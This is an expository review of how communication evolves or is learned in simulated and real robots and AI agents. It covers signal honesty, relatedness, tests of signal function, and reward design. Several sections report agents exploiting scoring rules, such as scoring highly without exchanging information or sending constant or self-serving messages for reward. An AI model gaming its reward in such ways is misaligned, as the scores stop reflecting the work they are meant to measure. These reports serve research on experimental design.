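But the robots never hid the food completely. They remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end, with an average attraction of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.2 when the program kept the lights random. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between senders and receivers. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if rivals respond, and robots responded less as the light became less informative. Selection against lighting up there therefore weakened, until mutation produced robots that did so as fast as selection removed them. A similar balance kept some silent agents in the population when alarm calls spread in Reggia and colleagues'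 grid world.

The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mitri and colleagues also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. Robots at the food then lit up 8% of the time instead of 12%, as a balance between mutation and selection would predict, but the light remained as informative as before. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, which made up for the lower rate of signalling. Some of the remaining information therefore came from the number of robots at the food, which a robot can't avoid adding to when it feeds.

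Weak selection also left a lot of variation. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, so withholding was the most common behaviour there, while 11.2% lit up more than half of the time. A population could therefore contain both honest and silent robots. About a third of robots avoided blue light.

The reason the lights lowered the average score is less clear. Mitri found that robots with moderate responses to blue light all foraged about equally well, with the best averaging 0.29, while the 2.3% with the most extreme responses averaged only 0.01. Mitri attributes the loss to this minority, but removing them would raise the average by only about 2%, so they can explain roughly half of the 4.7% deficit. The rest may come from small losses among the other robots.

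### How much relatedness is enough

In most animal groups, relatedness is between 0 and 1. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) tested five levels of relatedness by varying the number of clones in groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food. For example, a group with two sets of three clones and one pair has 56 ways of choosing a sender and a receiver. The two are clones in 14 of these, so the group's relatedness is 14/56, or 0.25. Other groups had a relatedness of 0, 0.54, 0.75 or 1. At each level, they evolved 30 populations for 500 generations, always breeding from the 20% of robots with the highest individual scores.

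They measured reliability by what robots saw on their way to the food. Whenever a robot saw blue light, the program ranked the four quarters of its view by brightness and recorded which one contained the food. If w₁ to w₄ are the shares of time steps in which the food was in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, then:

H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + w₃ ln w₃ + w₄ ln w₄)

reliability = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

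H measures uncertainty. It is highest, at 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and reliability is then 0. If the food is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, reliability is 0.32. If the food is always in the brightest quarter, reliability is 1.

Reliability is also 1 if the food is always in the darkest quarter. A light that always points away from food is still informative, because robots could evolve to drive the other way. Consistent deception works only until receivers adapt, so competing senders should end up with lights that reveal little about where the food is.

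Signal reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did foraging performance (0.64). When Mitri and colleagues made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, which suggests that its effect had depended on the signals. At a relatedness of 0, robots that could see the light performed worse than blind ones. The blind robots' lights were also more reliable, because no robot could respond to them and so there was no selection to hide the accidental cue.

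Signals became more reliable gradually as relatedness increased, although Hamilton's rule might suggest a sudden change from silence to honesty once r passes c/b. The change was probably gradual because b and c vary. A robot loses little by attracting others when few robots are at the food, but it may lose its place when six are already there. Higher relatedness makes signalling worthwhile in more of these situations.

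Complete relatedness was not necessary for good performance, since groups at 0.75 did about as well as clones. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a recent review, that even the slightest misalignment between individual and group interests can lead to a suboptimal result, and that this applies to signals too. That can happen, but these robots tolerated some misalignment without a measurable loss.

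The total amount of signalling did not change significantly with relatedness and was a poor guide to honesty. Related robots lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere. Among unrelated robots, populations that signalled more performed worse (a correlation of −0.49), while among clones they performed better (0.88). In animals, the amount of signalling can rise or fall with relatedness. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely when their nestmates are siblings, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Mitri and colleagues interpret both patterns as more reliable signalling.

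### The same conditions, different codes

Two populations with the same interests can evolve different signals by chance. *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (Wischmann, Floreano and Keller, 2012) describes 20 populations of simulated robots that evolved for 1,000 generations under identical conditions. Each population had 100 groups of 20 clones. A robot could detect the food only while on it, and could emit blue or green light. A robot's score was the share of time it spent on the food, and higher-scoring robots were more likely to become parents.

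In every population, robots evolved to show one colour on the food. In 11 populations they used no other signal. In the other nine, they also showed the second colour away from the food, in effect signalling that no food was there.

The populations began to diverge within the first ten generations. Where robots started using the second colour early, they came to depend on it, and blocking it lowered their performance in every generation after the first. Blocking it never had a significant effect in the one-signal populations. Random mutations at the start thus affected which signals selection could later improve. More distantly related animal species are less likely to evolve the same solution, according to the 2026 review *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*. Wischmann and colleagues' populations diverged even though they all started from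 random networks in the same environment.

Robots with one signal did better on their own, spending 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% for those with two. The experimenters then tested every pair of populations by putting ten robots from each into an arena together. The one-signal robots' score fell by 43.6% to 0.111, while the two-signal robots' score fell by 16.1% to 0.14.

One possible reason is that the populations used the colours differently. A robot that evolved to approach green would approach a competitor that showed green away from the food. This would mislead it as the deceptive lights misled Floreano and colleagues' robots, but the competitor's signal would not have evolved to deceive. The populations had never competed before, and selection for time spent on food had not favoured the ability to resist or disrupt another population's signals.

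### Honesty among strangers

Signals can also stay honest for reasons other than relatedness. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, by which a signal of quality is honest if sending it reduces the fitness of a high-quality sender less than that of a low-quality one. Suppose a male gains 5 units of fitness if a female accepts him, but displaying takes 3 units from a strong male and 7 from a weak one. A strong male would gain 2 units overall by displaying and a weak male would lose 2, so only strong males display and females can trust the display.

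Signalling can be honest even if it reduces every sender's fitness equally, provided that some senders benefit more from the response than others. If begging lowers any chick's fitness by 3 units, and food raises a hungry chick's fitness by 5 but a full chick's by 2, only the hungry chick gains by begging. In *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, Bullock showed mathematically that signalling can be stable without a handicap when the value of the response depends on the sender's quality.

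These mechanisms keep an animal from gaining by lying, but they don't give it a reason to tell the truth when doing so harms it. If a robot loses by attracting rivals to food it has found, making the signal use energy will not make it signal more. In another version of their relatedness experiment, Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for every time step in which a robot emitted light. Reliability still depended on relatedness in much the same way.

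Shared interests can give strangers a reason to be honest, as when Torney and colleagues' signallers gained from each other's later calls.

Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, tested how far shared interests are necessary. The model, in the chapter *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, is a game between a sender, which knows whether there is food, and a receiver, which does not. Food is present half of the time. The sender can call and lose C_S, and the receiver can respond and lose C_R. If the receiver responds when there is food, the sender gains P_S and the receiver gains P_R, either of which may be negative. Calling only when there is food, and responding only to calls, is evolutionarily stable if:

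P_S > C_S > 0 and P_R > C_R > 0

Each side must therefore gain more from a successful call than it loses by taking part. This is stricter than requiring a net gain for the pair.

Noble also simulated the game in populations of 100 agents for 500 generations, selecting parents by their payoffs in the game. C_S and C_R were 1, and P_S and P_R took every whole number from −5 to 5, with 25 runs for each combination. Some populations began with honest callers and others with silent agents. In both cases, communication did not survive where one side lost by it.

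Populations sometimes stayed silent even where both sides could have gained. If P_R is more than 2, a receiver does well by approaching every time, with or without a call, so the sender has no reason to call. When a call and an approach each lower fitness by 1, these silent populations have the same average fitness as communicating ones, although Noble writes that they missed a higher average. Honest callers lose 1 whenever there is food, their listeners save 1 whenever there is none, and the two cases are equally common. Communication would raise the average only if a call lowered fitness by less than 1.

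Noble then let the strength and cost of calls evolve. This tested Krebs and Dawkins's prediction that conflict leads to costly signals and cooperation to low-cost ones, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". Stable communication still required both sides to gain. When both did, calls were most costly if the receiver gained little, because receivers evolved to ignore weak calls, and became less costly as the receiver's gain increased.

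Two changes allowed senders to evolve signals that benefited them at the receivers' expense. In one, receivers earned a bonus for responding to weak signals, as if the same senses also helped them find food. In the other, receivers' thresholds for responding mutated more slowly than senders' calls. The first change created a situation like that of Floreano and colleagues' robots, which had a separate reason to approach blue light because robots that were feeding still emitted some of it.

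The handicap principle also held in this model. When senders always benefited from a response, whether or not there was food, communication almost disappeared. It largely returned when the penalty for calling without food was five times the usual one.

Other simulations produced mixed results. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble simulated contests in which two animals could observe each other's movements, and reliable signals of fighting ability did not evolve. Noble concluded that reliable communication evolved in "a surprisingly narrow range of circumstances", and that a serious gap remained between the models and what biologists observe in animals. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (2017) simulated signals whose meaning is set by convention. Populations became honest, cheating or silent depending on the payoffs and the initial mix of strategies.

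*Altruism in the Evolution of Communication* (1994), by David Ackley and Michael Littman, had reported a simulation result more favourable to honesty. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, they objected that existing models directly rewarded speakers when listeners behaved better. In their own model, truthful communication evolved even though speakers gained nothing tangible from it. Tal (1998), in a seminar summary of the paper, explains that agents communicated over roughly the same distance as they bred, so listeners were often relatives. The arrangement also allowed agents to exploit information from others.

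Noble tried to reproduce this effect by placing 100 agents on a grid where they communicated and bred only with their neighbours. Communication became more reliable where both sides already gained by it. But senders did not evolve to call at a loss, or even when the response did not affect them. Where a response harmed the sender, however, receivers no longer responded every time, and average fitness rose.

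The results may differ because competition extended over different distances. On Noble's grid, nine neighbouring agents competed to fill each square in the next generation, so an agent that helped a neighbour also helped a rival for the places around it. This can cancel much of the advantage of helping relatives. Ackley and Littman's agents lived in small groups and occasionally migrated to a nearby group, which could have allowed the offspring of successful groups to spread. Floreano and colleagues' clones competed with each other even less, because each robot competed with the whole population of 1,000, which included only nine of its clones. Placing offspring near their parents raises relatedness, but it favours honest signals only if the relatives who benefit are not also the main competitors.

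## How to test whether a signal has a function or is a side effect

A light that is brighter near food, or a call that is more common near a predator, may have no effect on any agent. Robots that gather at food make the area brighter just by being there, as Mitri and colleagues' robots did when the program switched their lights on at random. An agent's neural network can also produce such a correlation by accident, because the same few neurons often drive both movement and signalling. If food changes how an agent moves, it is likely to also change what the agent emits.

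An experimenter can find out more with a sequence of tests:

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the emission depend on the world? | Compare emissions with and without food or danger | Whether any agent responds |
| Do receivers respond? | Keep the receiver's situation the same and change only the message | Whether responding helps |
| Does the channel affect fitness? | Mute it and measure fitness again | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of an input |
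| Does the content affect fitness? | Scramble it, for example by delivering messages from another trial | Whether sending evolved because of this effect |

The experimenter can rerun evolution with receivers that never get the real messages. If agents still evolve to call near food, the calling did not need to affect listeners to evolve.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

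Lowe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents to play a game. Each agent chose from two, four or eight actions, and the rewards depended on both agents' choices. The program set new rewards at random in every round and showed them to both agents. Before acting, each agent sent the other a message, with no penalty for sending it. Their interests partly overlapped, so an agent could gain by announcing what it was about to do.

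The agents seemed to do this. Lowe and colleagues measured the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the action and at most 0.69 when there are two actions. It was about 0.2 in the two-action game, compared with 0.001 for random messages. They then trained new agents under altered conditions:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
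|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random message replaces each message before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The part of the network that produces messages is not trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks choose messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Messages were just as informative when they never reached the other agent, so their usefulness can't explain why they became informative. The agents' rewards were also about the same. The messages were informative because the network produced them from the same internal layer it used to choose actions. That layer had learned to distinguish situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different messages before different actions. With separate networks for messages and actions, most of the relationship between the two disappeared.

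In the normal condition, receivers mostly ignored the messages. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of two-action games and in at least 97% of the larger ones. The messages were also redundant, since the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action nearly as well. Similarly, a robot with a compass that points to the food has little need for signals about where the food is.

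Lowe and colleagues suggest that such accidental correlations could also arise in other agents that use part of the same network to produce both messages and actions, though they do not claim that this happens often. They did not study evolved agents, but many evolved agents also use one small network for both.

Listening is also hard to measure by correlation. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and its partner always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which change every round, so over many rounds the partner may choose each action equally often after each message. The messages and the partner's actions then look unrelated, although the partner uses every message. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend intervening instead, by holding the situation fixed, changing the message and recording how the receiver's choice changes. They call this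 measure the causal influence of communication, and other researchers have used a version of it as a training reward.

The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats a high causal influence as enough to establish positive listening "and thus communication". The biologists' definition requires more. An agent that walks toward the sound of chewing is also listening, and the sound influences it, but the sound is only a cue.

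### Why muting can mislead

If receivers respond, the next step is to mute the channel and see whether fitness falls, but it can fall even if the messages contained no information. Suppose a neuron switches on a robot's wheels when its total input exceeds 1. It receives a constant signal of 1 from the partner, multiplied by a connection weight of 2, and its other inputs add between −0.5 and 0.5. The total is always at least 1.5, so the wheels always turn. Muting the signal lowers the total by 2 and the robot stops, even though a signal that never changes carries no information. This may have happened to Montes-Gonzalez's beacon users.

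To judge how useful a communication channel is, Lowe and colleagues suggest training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. They advise against judging this by removing the channel after training. Comparing the two sets shows how much having a channel helps, but not which part of the message matters.

Scrambling can separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the real message, and with a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. The total effect is the sum of two parts:

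real − none = (other − none) + (real − other)

A message's effect on accuracy has two parts, the effect of receiving a message about the wrong problem and the further effect of the right content. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, the real message raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. A message about another problem raised it by 8.33, so the right content added only 6.67. On a different set of problems, a message about the wrong problem lowered the same model's accuracy by 6.17 points and the right content raised it by 5.17, so muting alone would have shown only the net drop of 1 point.

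Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write its own message with the same amount of computation. If this message works as well as the sender's, the benefit comes from the extra computation and does not require a second agent. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses similar controls and adds random messages with the same mean and variance as the real ones, to separate the effects of a message's content from those of the input's strength.

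A scrambled message should differ from the real one only in the feature under test. The receivers in Bernard and colleagues' study did hardly any worse when the strength of the signal became uninformative, but they did worse when its timing changed. An experimenter who had scrambled only the strength would have concluded that the signal had no function.

Measuring fitness can also miss a signal's function. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, tested two robots that had to reach food among obstacles. Over 500 episodes, one robot succeeded in 49.8% with the signal and 49.0% without it, and the other succeeded in 71.2% with it and 73.4% without it. Montes-Gonzalez nevertheless concludes that the signal's function was to help stuck robots start moving again.

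The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because with 500 episodes in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between conditions is about six percentage points. But the evidence about stuck robots comes from comparing moments when a robot heard the signal with moments when it did not. A robot heard the signal only once its partner had reached the food, so those moments could differ in other ways. The experiment also provides little evidence about why sending evolves, because the score rewarded signalling at the food and a fixed rule made robots signal there 90% of the time.

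### Calls that help the caller

Nunley's predator experiment suits these tests because the same task produced calls with different functions. Two clones moved around a space divided into 16 cells, and only one received a warning about which kind of cover was safe. A predator attacked every 150 time steps, five times in each trial.

A network of five neurons controlled each agent's movement and a call that was either on or off. Each agent had a single sound input, which added its partner's call to its own call from the previous time step, so it could not directly tell the two apart.

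Calling earned nothing. To classify the controllers of the 112 pairs with a perfect score of 1, Nunley put single agents in safe cover, in unsafe cover or under no threat, and recorded their calls and movements with and without self-hearing. Three strategies accounted for 81% of the agents. Nunley then blocked the sounds in the full task:

| Strategy | Share of the 112 | Score without self-hearing | Score without partner's calls | Score without either |
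|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers, which call once they reach safe cover | 39% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm callers, which call throughout a threat | 22% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers, which call during a threat and need to hear themselves | 20% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The score of 0.58 is close to what a pair would get if the unwarned agent guessed. In each trial, a pair has ten chances to survive, five for each agent. If the warned agent always survives and the other guesses, the pair survives 7.5 times on average, but only about 5.5 times in the worst of 20 trials. The score gives 90% of the weight to the worst trial and 10% to the average, so guessing would yield 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.57. Muting the partner therefore seems to have removed the information and done little other damage. Nunley did not scramble the calls, but this match provides some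 of the evidence that scrambling them would have.

If both agents guess, the same calculation gives about 0.24. Self-regulatory callers scored 0.23 without sound, so even the warned agent apparently could no longer use its warning. Normally its call feeds back into its own network and keeps the escape going. Nunley notes that the sound may act as an external memory, which a network with more than five neurons might not need.

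Self-regulatory callers scored low without self-hearing partly because Nunley included agents in that group only if losing self-hearing had already disrupted them when tested alone. The link between dependence on self-hearing and the timing of calls is more informative. Of the agents that called during a threat, 47% depended on hearing themselves, compared with 10% of those that called from safety, when they had no escape left to sustain.

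Safety callers show that a call can be a side effect and still have a function. Reaching cover triggers the call, which does nothing to get the caller there. If the call began as an accident of how the network responded to safe cover, it was at first a cue. But it guides the partner, and because the two are clones with a shared score, selection could preserve and improve it for that reason, which would make it a signal. Nunley's tests establish that the partner uses the call, but not whether selection shaped it for that use. Evolving pairs that cannot hear each other would help answer this. If safety calls appeared just as often in those pairs, they would probably be accidents of the network.

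In Maynard Smith and Harper's sense, a signal evolves because of its effect on others, so when a self-regulatory caller uses its own voice to keep itself moving, that part of the call's function is not communication. The partner could then have learned to follow a sound that evolved for another purpose. The effect on the caller could also be a side effect of how agents respond to partners, since clones that evolve to flee when they hear a partner will respond to their own calls in the same way.

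If a call meant only "predator", the partner would have to guess which of two kinds of cover was safe, yet the pairs with alarm callers never lost an agent. Nunley averaged the calls over both kinds of cover, which may have hidden the reason. An agent that called only when the first kind was safe, wherever it was standing, would look the same in these averages as one that called in response to any threat. Some alarm callers may therefore use a referential signal that indicates which cover is safe.

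The averages missed other signals too. Twelve agents called about equally in all the conditions, and eight of these did not react to a sudden change between safe and unsafe cover either. But these agents also survived less often when Nunley removed communication from the full task, so their calls seem to have had a function that the first test in the sequence would not detect.

The percentages cover only the best 5% of runs. The other 95% might have had a different mix of strategies, or calls that did nothing.

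Nunley suggests that self-regulation could help explain why some animals still call when alone. If so, loud background noise should disrupt animals that call while fleeing more than those that call from a safe place.

### Robots that announce a decision

An earlier experiment also let robots hear themselves. In *Evolution of Signalling in a Group of Robots Controlled by Dynamic Neural Networks*, Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2007) placed two simulated clones in a round arena with a lamp in the middle and a dark band around it. The robots had to go through the band to the lamp if there was a gap, and move away if there wasn't. A robot could tell that there was no gap only by following the band for long enough without finding one.

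Each robot had a loudspeaker that was either on or off, and a microphone that picked up both robots' sounds. The score depended on how close the robots ended up to the lamp, or how far from it, with a deduction for collisions. The robots got no points for making sound and could complete the task without it.

Five of 20 runs produced successful pairs, and four of these pairs used sound. Those four were almost silent when there was a gap. Without a gap, one robot made a sound after circling for some time, and both robots then left the band. With their microphones off, these pairs still found the gap, but they kept circling when there was none. Their scores in those trials fell from at least 1.95 out of 2 to between 1.05 and 1.27. Turning off the microphones is a fairly safe test here, because the robots normally heard silence for most of a trial. The fifth pair never used sound, and turning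 its microphones off made no difference.

Turning off the microphones removed a robot's own sound as well as its partner's, so Ampatzis and colleagues also tested robots that could hear only themselves. These pairs did worse than usual, which shows that the partner's sound mattered. The robot that decided first in effect decided for both. In *Evolution of Signaling in a Multi-Robot System* (2008), they argue that this makes decisions faster and more robust when noisy sensors or movements delay one of the robots.

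They also transferred one of the signalling controllers to real robots, which made no mistakes in 40 trials. The same robot always signalled first. The other robot took longer to decide when it was alone, so its partner's sound helped it decide faster.

The sound is also risky, because a robot that decides wrongly leads its partner into the same mistake. The four signalling pairs did better overall than the silent one, but a single silent pair is a weak basis for comparison.

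Disabling a neuron can be a misleading test of whether sound matters, because it removes everything the neuron does, while turning off the microphone removes only the sound input. In *Supporting material for the paper* (2006), a supplement to the journal article, Ampatzis and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity. Fixing the neuron connected to the microphone stopped the silent pair from leaving the band, even though that pair did not use sound. Every neuron in these networks was connected to every other, so this one presumably had other effects on behaviour.

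Ampatzis and colleagues then tested whether signalling had evolved because of noise and delay. They removed the noise and started the robots at exactly opposite points of the arena, so that both would always reach the same decision at the same moment. A robot could then learn nothing new from its partner's sound. Eleven of 20 new runs succeeded, and at least two of the successful pairs still made a sound before turning around and failed to turn around without it.

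Signalling may have evolved in these runs by chance. Ampatzis and colleagues also suggest that a robot may change direction more easily when it hears a clear cue, even one it makes itself. The sound could then have begun as a way for the robot to control its own behaviour, as in Nunley's self-regulatory callers, and become useful to the partner later. Evolving robots that hear only themselves would test this, because the sound should still evolve if helping the emitter control itself is enough for selection to favour it.

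## What happens when communication itself is scored

Ampatzis and colleagues' robots evolved sounds that earned them no points, but experimenters cannot count on this. Populations can stay silent even where signals would help, and Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues conclude in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) that communication emerges only under specific conditions. When signals do evolve, they can take a long time, as they did in Bernard and colleagues' populations without the timing cue.

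Agents trained by reinforcement learning can get stuck in the same way. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain that a listener learns to ignore a speaker that sends random symbols, so the speaker has no reason to send informative ones. Even a weakly informative signal may not help, because if one action is right 60% of the time and the signal lowers that to 55%, the listener should still choose the same action.

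Some experimenters include communication in the score. They may reward agents for sending a signal, for sending one that leads to the right response, or for influencing others through signals. These rewards can get communication started, but communication that appears this way is weaker evidence that agents would communicate for other reasons.

### Rewarding a match

In *Synthetic Ethology* (1992), MacLennan describes a world built to select for cooperation. Each of 100 agents has a private situation, numbered from 1 to 8, and all of them can read one public symbol, which also has eight possible values. On its turn, an agent looks up the symbol and its own situation in an inherited table. It then follows the table's entry, either replacing the symbol or acting by naming a situation. If the action matches the situation of the agent that last sent a symbol, both agents gain a point.

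After each agent has had 50 turns, the program replaces one agent with a child of two others. At each draw, agent k becomes a parent with probability:

p_k = F_k / (P × F)

F_k is the agent's score, F is the average score and P is the number of agents. Agents with low scores are more likely to die. MacLennan describes the agents as surviving, but the program selects them for successful matches.

Agents that guess should average 6.25 points (25 × 1/8 × 2), because if they act on half of their turns, they are right one time in eight, and each match gives a point to two agents. After 5,000 births, populations averaged 6.31 when the program overwrote every symbol with a random one, compared with 11.63 when the symbols worked.

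A third version let agents learn by correcting a table entry after a wrong action, and these populations averaged 59.65. Much of that score came from repetition rather than better communication, because situations stayed the same for ten turns and an agent could correct itself once, then repeat the right answer up to nine times. These populations scored about 45 from the start.

*On Simulating the Evolution of Communication* (Noble and Cliff, 1996) repeated a later version of the experiment, published by MacLennan and Gordon Burghardt. Working symbols again raised the average score over 20 runs, from 6.74 to 12.71. But the apparent effect of learning on evolution depended on the order in which the program gave agents their turns. Scores rose faster with learning than without it if the order was random, and more slowly otherwise.

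Noble and Cliff also found that agents could earn a high score without exchanging any information. Suppose every agent sends a symbol only in situation 1, and otherwise acts as if the last sender was in situation 1. Agents then act on seven-eighths of their turns and are almost always right, for a score of 50 × 7/8 × 2 = 87.5. If they used a perfect code for all eight situations but spent half their turns sending, they would score only 50. The 87.5-point strategy would work just as well if the program scrambled every symbol, because no agent needs to read them.

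MacLennan had noticed a weaker form of this strategy, in which agents sent symbols in only some situations and guessed among those situations. Rewarding a match with any other agent removed the advantage. But a guess then almost always matched one of the 99 other agents, so agents gained little by communicating. MacLennan kept the original rule and considered the loophole minor.

With eight symbols, the 87.5-point strategy did not fully evolve in Noble and Cliff's simulations, but populations seemed to drift toward it. By the end, the most popular symbol accounted for 41% of use, compared with 12.5% if agents had used all eight equally.

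They also criticise designing a simulation to produce a phenomenon and then reporting it as a surprising result. That is a fair objection to using this world to explain why communication evolves, but the world can still show whether a code can form from random tables. Success was not guaranteed. When MacLennan let only the two highest scorers breed, communication never evolved, apparently because early communicators scored lower than lucky guessers.

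### Full reward without a shared code

A setup that rewards both agents for a successful response resembles a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) used such a game to test whether agents that coordinate perfectly also understand each other.

A sender sees a red or green light, and a receiver in another room opens or closes a switch. Both gain 1 point if the action is right for the light and lose 1 if it isn't. Neither agent knows in advance which action is right for which light, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. Agents play both roles and learn from their rewards; they do not evolve.

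In 1,000 repetitions, pairs averaged the maximum reward after 10,000 rounds. But receivers did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal only 49% of the time.

This can happen because each direction of communication can have its own code. Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Ann says "ba" for red, and Bo has learned to open the switch when he hears it. Bo says "ba" for green, and Ann has learned to close the switch when she hears it. Communication always succeeds in both directions, yet Ann responds to "ba" by closing the switch and says "ba" to get Bo to open it. The two codes form separately, so they should agree about half the time.

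Whether this is a misunderstanding is debatable, because Ann never learns which action Bo takes, so her "intent" is only the action she would take as a receiver. Still, the difference matters when a third agent joins. If Cy says "ba" for red, Bo responds correctly and Ann does not. After another 10,000 rounds, groups of three that began as pairs averaged a reward of only 0.80, or success in 90% of rounds.

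Groups that started with three agents, all of which played with each other, averaged 0.99, and receivers acted as senders intended 98% of the time. In a group of Ann, Bo and Cy, Bo and Cy must both use words that Ann understands, so they speak alike. Ann and Cy must also speak alike for Bo to understand them. All three therefore use the same code, and each learns to understand it from the others. This reasoning no longer applies if two of the three never play together, and in those groups receivers again acted as intended only half of the time.

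Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code requires at least three agents that all interact. So a perfect score between fixed partners is weak evidence of shared meaning, and pairing the agents with new partners is a better test.

### Rewarding the message

It is simpler to give agents points for sending signals, but this can make constant noise the best policy. Suppose a sender finds food on 20% of time steps. A receiver that travels to the sender loses 0.3 points, and gains 1 point if there is food. The two share a score, and the experimenter adds 0.2 points for every call. The table gives the average score per step:

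| Sender | Receiver | No bonus | 0.2 for every call | 0.2 for a call at food, −0.2 for any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls | Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls only at food | Stays | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calls only at food | Follows calls | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always calls | Stays | 0 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Always calls | Follows calls | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.22 |

With a bonus for every call, the best pair is a sender that always calls and a receiver that ignores the calls. A bonus below 0.175 would make honest calling the best policy overall, but the pair might never reach it. As long as the receiver stays put, constant calling earns five times as much as honest calling, whatever the size of the bonus, and once calls are constant, a receiver that follows them lowers the score.

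Deducting points for calls made away from food fixes the scoring problem, but it also means that the experimenter has decided what the call means. Agents that call only near food now score higher than agents that never call or call indiscriminately, even before any agent listens. Listening then raises the score further.

Knoester, McKinley and colleagues (2007), in *Directed Evolution of Communication and Cooperation in Digital Organisms*, ran into a similar problem in Avida, a platform where short computer programs copy themselves with mutations. Up to 3,600 programs each occupied a cell with a random identifying number, and each could message the neighbour it faced. The experimenters wanted at least 95% of messages to carry the largest of these numbers.

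Programs in Avida compete for processor time. A program with more "merit" runs more instructions and so copies itself faster, and its merit is multiplied by a reward for each task it performs:

merit = base merit × reward for task 1 × reward for task 2 × …

One task required a program to send any cell's number. Another required it to receive at least one message and then send the largest cell number it knew, including its own. Selection favoured fast copying, and the experimenters tied copying speed to sending these messages, which had no other use.

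With these two rewards, more than half of the messages carried no cell's number. Of the rest, more than three quarters carried the sender's own number. A program could earn the reward for the largest known number by sending its own, as long as it had received only smaller ones.

Knoester and colleagues then cut a program's merit by 75% each time it sent a message without a cell's number. This helped little until they also placed offspring next to their parents, so that neighbours were often relatives. Local placement alone did not produce the desired behaviour either. When they also replaced the reward for sending any cell's number with one for sending the program's own, 98.3% of messages in one trial carried the largest number. Making the send instruction use more processor time also worked, but more slowly.

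The rewards had a lasting effect on how some programs reproduced. In one population, the dominant program came to depend on messages from others, reproducing only after it received a number larger than its own. The experimenters had never required this. *Using Group Selection to Evolve Leadership in Populations of Self-Replicating Digital Organisms*, a separate paper by the same group from the same year, describes using selection between populations to evolve programs that elect a leader.

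### Rewarding influence

A reward for influence avoids having to specify what a signal should mean. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent k the reward:

r = αe + βc

Here e is the reward from the game, c is the agent's influence on others, and α and β set their weights. Influence is:

c = Σ_j D_KL[p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)]

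The first probability is how likely agent j is to take each action a_j in its situation s_j, given what agent k just did. The second is the average of that probability over everything k could have done instead. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose j would on average be equally likely to go north or stay put, but k's move raises the probability of going north to 0.9. Then k's influence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If k's move changes nothing, its influence is 0.

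The agents played two games in which they collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Those with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more than agents without it, including agents that could also see each other's actions. In one game, an influencer moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movement signaled to another agent that there was an apple outside that agent's view.

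In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave the agents a separate channel for messages and rewarded them for how much each message influenced what others did next. Agents again learned faster and collected more for most of training. In one of the games, the best setting for α was 0, so influence alone trained the messages. A constant message would have earned no reward, because it can't change what a listener does from one moment to the next.

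Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful, because a listener trained only on the game's reward is free to ignore them. Their agents did earn more when messages influenced them more. But listeners may still follow harmful signals that they are free to ignore. In Floreano and colleagues' experiment, many robots that were unrelated to one another approached blue light, even though the lights lowered their average score.

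A year later, Eccles and colleagues turned Lowe and colleagues' ideas of positive signalling and positive listening into training goals. They encouraged speakers to maximise the average of:

λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²

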